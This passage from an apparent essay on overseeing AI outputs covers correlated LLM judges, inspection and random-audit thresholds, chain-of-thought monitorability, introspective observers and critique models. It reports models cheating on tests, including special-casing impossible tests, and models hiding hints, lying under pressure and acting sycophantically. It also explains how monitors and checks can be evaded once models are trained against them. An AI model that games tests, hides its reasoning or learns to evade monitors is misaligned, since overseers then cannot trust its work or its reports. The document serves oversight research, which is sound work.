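Two judges with the same bias are correlated cues. If both favour long answers, a padded wrong answer will impress both of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this happens with nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that *n* such judges are worth is

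$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

which for nine judges is about 2.18. However many similar judges joined the panel, it would never be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be wrong together. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was whatever most people chose. But differences in difficulty, judged by how much people disagreed, explained little of the panel's shortfall.

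Adding more judges hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the same kinds of task. When they replaced one or two of the most accurate members of panels of five or seven with less accurate judges that made different mistakes, their measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, which means even a very large jury is worth barely more than one vote.

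A different kind of evidence is more promising than another opinion on the same text. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested for lies by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answers to neutral questions about the same fact. If a model gives one answer in a press statement and another when someone simply asks, one of them is probably a lie. This test takes several extra queries for each output, and it can't catch sincere mistakes, because a model that is wrong about a fact will give the same wrong answer both times. Training could also defeat it by making the model repeat the false answer to the neutral questions.

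A model's internal activity can supply another cue. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) looked for the sentences in a model's reasoning that committed it to a user's wrong answer. The researchers removed each sentence in turn, let the model continue from that point 20 times, and counted a sentence as sycophantic if removing it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. Simple probes were 74% to 85% accurate at distinguishing these sentences from ones that committed the model to the right answer (guessing would give 50%). That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3 to 2.0 if both kinds of error are equally common. The four models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the probes only had to classify the most decisive sentences, so the cue may be weaker in ordinary use.

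An overseer with several judges still has to decide how many must approve. Suppose three independent judges each accept 84% of good outputs and 16% of bad ones. If two approvals are enough, the panel accepts 93% of good outputs and 7% of bad ones. If all three must approve, it accepts 59% and 0.4%. The majority rule is better at a β of 1, but at a β of 10 unanimity captures more than twice as much of the possible gain. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* shows that a simple majority can also be the wrong rule for animal groups, depending on the error costs and the base rate.

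Training on the judges' combined verdict can also make them less independent. It favours outputs that all the judges like, including those that appeal to a bias they share, so the bad outputs that remain will tend to be ones that the judges get wrong together. An estimate of the correlation between their errors made before training may therefore be too low afterwards.

### Paying for inspection

Sometimes an overseer can settle whether an output is good by examining it properly, for example by reading the whole passage behind an answer. This adds a third option to accepting and rejecting. Let *u* be the probability that an output is bad, which is 1 − *q* in the earlier notation, and let *k* be the cost of an inspection that always gives the right answer. Compared with rejecting the output, the options are worth

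$$\text{accept: } (1-u)B - uC \qquad \text{inspect: } (1-u)B - k$$

Inspecting is better than accepting when *uC* is greater than *k*, and better than rejecting when (1 − *u*)*B* is greater than *k*. The overseer should therefore inspect when

$$\frac{k}{C} < u < 1 - \frac{k}{B}$$

If *C* is 20, *B* is 1 and *k* is 0.2, the overseer should inspect any output with between a 1% and an 80% chance of being bad. Without inspection, the overseer would have to reject every output with more than a 4.8% chance of being bad. So inspection mostly lets the overseer accept good outputs it would otherwise reject.

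The rule comes from medicine, where a doctor can treat a patient, test first or do nothing. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces it to papers by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980, and gives a version for imperfect tests. With the same costs, an inspection that catches 90% of bad outputs but wrongly fails 10% of good ones is worthwhile only when *u* is between 1.7% and 24%. Above 24%, too many of the outputs that pass would still be bad.

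An overseer can use both inspection and the original cue. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs in Gray Swan's tests. The table compares four policies for 1,000 runs at that rate, assuming the costs above, a cue with a d′ of 2 and perfect inspection.

| Policy | Runs inspected | Net gain, in units of *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 |
| Judge by the cue alone | 0 | 338 |
| Inspect everything | 1,000 | 614 |
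| Inspect only when the cue leaves *u* between 1% and 80% | 696 | 649 |

Inspection is far more valuable than the cue here because the effort it takes is small compared with the harm from an acceptance error. The cue still saves about 300 inspections because it identifies some runs that are almost certainly honest and others that are almost certainly not.

When an output must pass two checks, their order doesn't affect the verdict but does affect the cost, because an output that fails the first check doesn't need the second. Suppose automatic tests cost 1 unit and a human review costs 20, and each passes 60% of programs. Running the tests first costs an average of 13 units per program, while starting with the review costs 20.6. Böttcher and Felder assume that medical tests make independent errors given the patient's true condition, but note that this may not hold in practice.

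Inspections can lose value if developers reward a model for passing them. If the imperfect inspection's catch rate fell from 90% to 70%, inspecting would be worthwhile only when *u* was between 2.1% and 10%. An overseer who didn't notice the drop would keep inspecting outputs that they should now reject.

### Auditing accepted outputs at random

An overseer who follows the inspection rule never looks closely at outputs that seem to have less than a 1% chance of being bad. If the mimics have improved since the overseer made that estimate, bad outputs will pass and may never be noticed. The overseer can't learn the acceptance error rate from the outputs they do inspect, because those are the ones that looked doubtful.

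The remedy is to inspect some accepted outputs at random, even though under the rule each of those inspections is a waste. This argument follows from the logic of the rule, not from an experiment. The harm that a single inspection is likely to prevent may not justify the effort, but the inspection also tests the estimate behind every other acceptance. The selection has to be random because the error rate among the most suspicious accepted outputs would not represent the rest.

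If the overseer audits 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs and finds them all good, the overseer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are bad. Detecting a large increase takes fewer audits. If the rate rose to 5%, 60 audits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad output. Inspecting a few rejected outputs at random would show how much good work the overseer is rejecting.

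Audits are less practical for rare, severe harms. If *C* were 2,000 instead of 20, the rule would allow only one bad output in 10,000, and showing that the rate was that low would take about 30,000 clean audits. In both examples, the audits would cost as much as three acceptance errors.

Random selection stops a model from learning which outputs will be audited, but it can still learn which errors the inspectors miss. If a developer adds audit results to the reward, training can reinforce those errors, and the measured error rate may then fall even as the true rate rises.

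### Cues that are hard to fake

A cue reliably separates good outputs from bad ones when it is very hard to produce a bad output that has it. Confident wording is a poor cue because a model can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one just as easily. Passing a test that the model has never seen is a better one because it is much harder to do without a working program.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of improving the evidence. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a checking program can verify that every step follows from the ones before. A sound checker will reject any proof of a false statement, however persuasive the model has become. But somebody has to translate the original question into the formal language, and if they translate it wrongly, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Most of what overseers judge, such as advice or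 summaries, also has no formal statement to check.

A pass on a program's tests is easier to fake because the tests cover only some cases. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of a programming benchmark in which researchers altered the tests so that no valid solution could pass. The instructions told the model, Qwen3.6-27B, to report flawed tests, and the system undid any changes the model made to the test files. Thirty runs passed anyway, and an AI reviewer confirmed 20 of them as cheating. In 13 of the 20, the program treated the tested cases as exceptions. In another, the model did not make the change the user had asked for and instead created a missing file that a test required.

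The model could see which tests it had to pass, so it could write a program that worked only on those tests. Hidden tests are harder to game, but they take work to write, and they become less useful each time a developer uses their results as a reward. Varying the tests slows this decline. Impossible tests also help, because if a program passes one, the overseer knows that something is wrong.

### Reasoning that a task requires

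Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can be misleading, because a model may settle on an answer for one reason and write down another. But Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a model can't do a calculation without writing it down, it has to leave evidence of the calculation in its reasoning, which limits what it can conceal.

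They had tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the test on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026). For each model, they chose 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer, and planted a hint pointing to a wrong answer. A simple hint gave that answer directly in data attached to the question. A complex hint required a calculation, such as adding the positions of two letters in the alphabet and taking the remainder after dividing by four. They counted how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint.

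With simple hints, this excess was positive for all eleven models, ranging from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always showed the calculation. The result supports the argument for a range of current models, but the test can't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't work the hint out or because reasoning made it less willing to use the hint.

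The result is less reassuring for sycophancy, because agreeing with a user takes no calculation. A user's stated opinion resembles a simple hint, and models often followed simple hints without saying so. An overseer should therefore expect written reasoning to be a better cue for complicated cheating than for sycophancy.

There were exceptions even with complex hints. Qwen3.5-122B had an excess of 17 points, though Dhoot and colleagues tested it with a different kind of complex hint from the others. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B each had an excess of 5 points. Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. The researchers compared accuracy with and without reasoning on five kinds of puzzle. Reasoning raised accuracy at multiplying large numbers by at most 12 points for Opus 4.8 but by 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5. Most models could solve simple logic puzzles without written reasoning,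 but gpt-oss-120b needed it. An overseer can't assume that a task that forced one model to write out its reasoning will force the next model to do so, especially as models become more capable.

Models often showed their work even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues think training may have made this a habit, and warn that it could disappear if developers train models against a monitor that reads their reasoning. They also compared versions of one open model, OLMo-3, from different stages of training. Of the answers that followed a simple hint, 43% concealed it after the model had learned from examples, and 57% did after it had trained on preferences between answers. The overall share of hints it followed fell from 19% to 15%. Results from one family of models can't show how common this is, but they suggest that ordinary preference training can weaken the cue even without a monitor.

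To keep the reasoning informative, developers therefore have to avoid rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks. The drawback is that they have to leave some objectionable reasoning uncorrected. Dhoot and colleagues also checked only whether a model had written out the calculation, and a monitor might fail to understand reasoning even when it is written out.

### Checks that stay out of training

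Even a good check can stop working once developers use its results to reward a model during training. They can avoid this by using some checks only to decide whether to trust a model, and never to train it. But they then lose a direct way to correct the problems those checks find.

Research on *introspective oversight* from November 2026 shows what such a check could look like. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the *observer*, alongside its usual role as an assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant's behaviour, and the assistant never sees the questions or answers. Both roles use the same network, so the observer can draw on the internal activity that produced the assistant's answer as well as on the text.

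The observer learned from nearly 50,000 examples. In half of them, it received a user's message and had to predict a feature of the assistant's reply. In the other half, instructions hidden from the observer had given the assistant a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the assistant's behaviour. The researchers could check the answers against what the assistant did.

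They then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour it had not trained on. To find out what the assistant believed, they asked it the same question without pressure. In the test of lies, for instance, the assistant had to give the same answer in at least 12 of 15 neutral trials, and a different one in at least 4 of 5 trials after the user announced a harmful aim. The paper reports the area under the ROC curve but no error rates at a particular threshold. The last two columns give estimates of d′ and the acceptance error rate, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

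| What the observer had to detect | Items | Area under ROC curve | Estimated d′ | Bad outputs missed if 10% of good ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a moral verdict to suit the user | 1,500 | 0.863 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Answering falsely after the user states a harmful aim | 146 | 0.814 | 1.3 | 51% |
| Cheating on programming tasks | 40 | 0.985 | 3.1 | 4% |
| Claiming to be human or to have run code | 400 | 0.984 | 3.0 | 4% |
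| Estimates influenced by irrelevant values | 262 | 0.890 | – | – |

(The last test had three possible answers, so the conversion doesn't apply.)

The observer's average score was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a larger model that read the transcripts and 0.776 for simply asking the assistant. Two other models trained on the same examples scored below 0.70, which suggests that sharing the assistant's network helps. The observer's advantage over the best alternative, an assistant trained and prompted to be honest, is less secure. That assistant averaged 0.884 and did about as well as the observer on four of the five tests, so the whole difference comes from the test of irrelevant values. When the observer reasoned before giving a probability, its average fell to 0.823, no better than the larger model's.

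The tests also contained far more bad behaviour than an overseer would usually see. The researchers found only 73 cases of lying under harmful pressure and 3,983 honest ones, then selected equal numbers of each. In the original mixture, an observer that flagged 10% of honest answers would catch about 36 lies and raise nearly 400 false alarms.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade them. Keeping the reports out of the reward may not be enough, because the two roles are connected. Training the observer also changed the assistant, and asking the assistant directly then worked much better, with a score of 0.892. Training that made the assistant deceptive might likewise make the observer less truthful. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an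 outside overseer can't use it without the developer's help.

### Critics that help the judge

A *critique model* looks for faults in an output and describes them. It can help a human judge mainly by making inspection faster, because checking one suspected mistake takes less time than searching the whole output. If a critic reduced *k* from 0.2 to 0.05 without missing any faults, an overseer with a *C* of 20 and a *B* of 1 should inspect outputs that have a 0.25% to 95% chance of being bad.

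*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model trained on examples to criticise its own mathematical answers. It approved 98.8% of the right answers but caught only 11.4% of the wrong ones. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.05, so the critic had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but was far too lenient. With the same d′, a threshold that caught half of the wrong answers would also reject about 15% of the right ones. Rewarding the model for accurate criticism seems to have done more than shift its threshold. The share of faulty steps it caught rose from 31.6% to 57.3%, and a combined measure of how well it approved correct work and caught errors also improved, though another AI model determined which steps counted as faulty.

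When most outputs are good, even a lenient critic's complaints can often be false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The original critic would correctly criticise about 11 of them and wrongly criticise about 11 of the 900 right ones, so about half of its complaints would be false. A judge then either loses time checking the false complaints or trusts them and rejects good work.

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that critics trained on examples often reached the right verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning. Their verdicts were more accurate than a model's criticism of its own work, but their comments barely helped another model correct its answers. A person who reads such a critique may become more confident for a bad reason. The experiments measured the critics' verdicts or the improvement in a model's answers, so they don't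 show how much critics help human judges.

Developers can filter out misleading criticism if they already know the right answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The researchers keep the criticism for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer is correct. Relevance matters because a strong model may correct itself even after vague or irrelevant criticism.

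Overseers can't use that filter on questions whose answers they can't check, which is where they most need help. On those questions, a developer might reward critics for convincing the judge, which would encourage plausible complaints whether or not they were true. A model trained against a fixed critic could also learn to make the mistakes that the critic misses. Regular tests that mix planted mistakes with sound work would show whether a critic was still catching faults and how many it was inventing.
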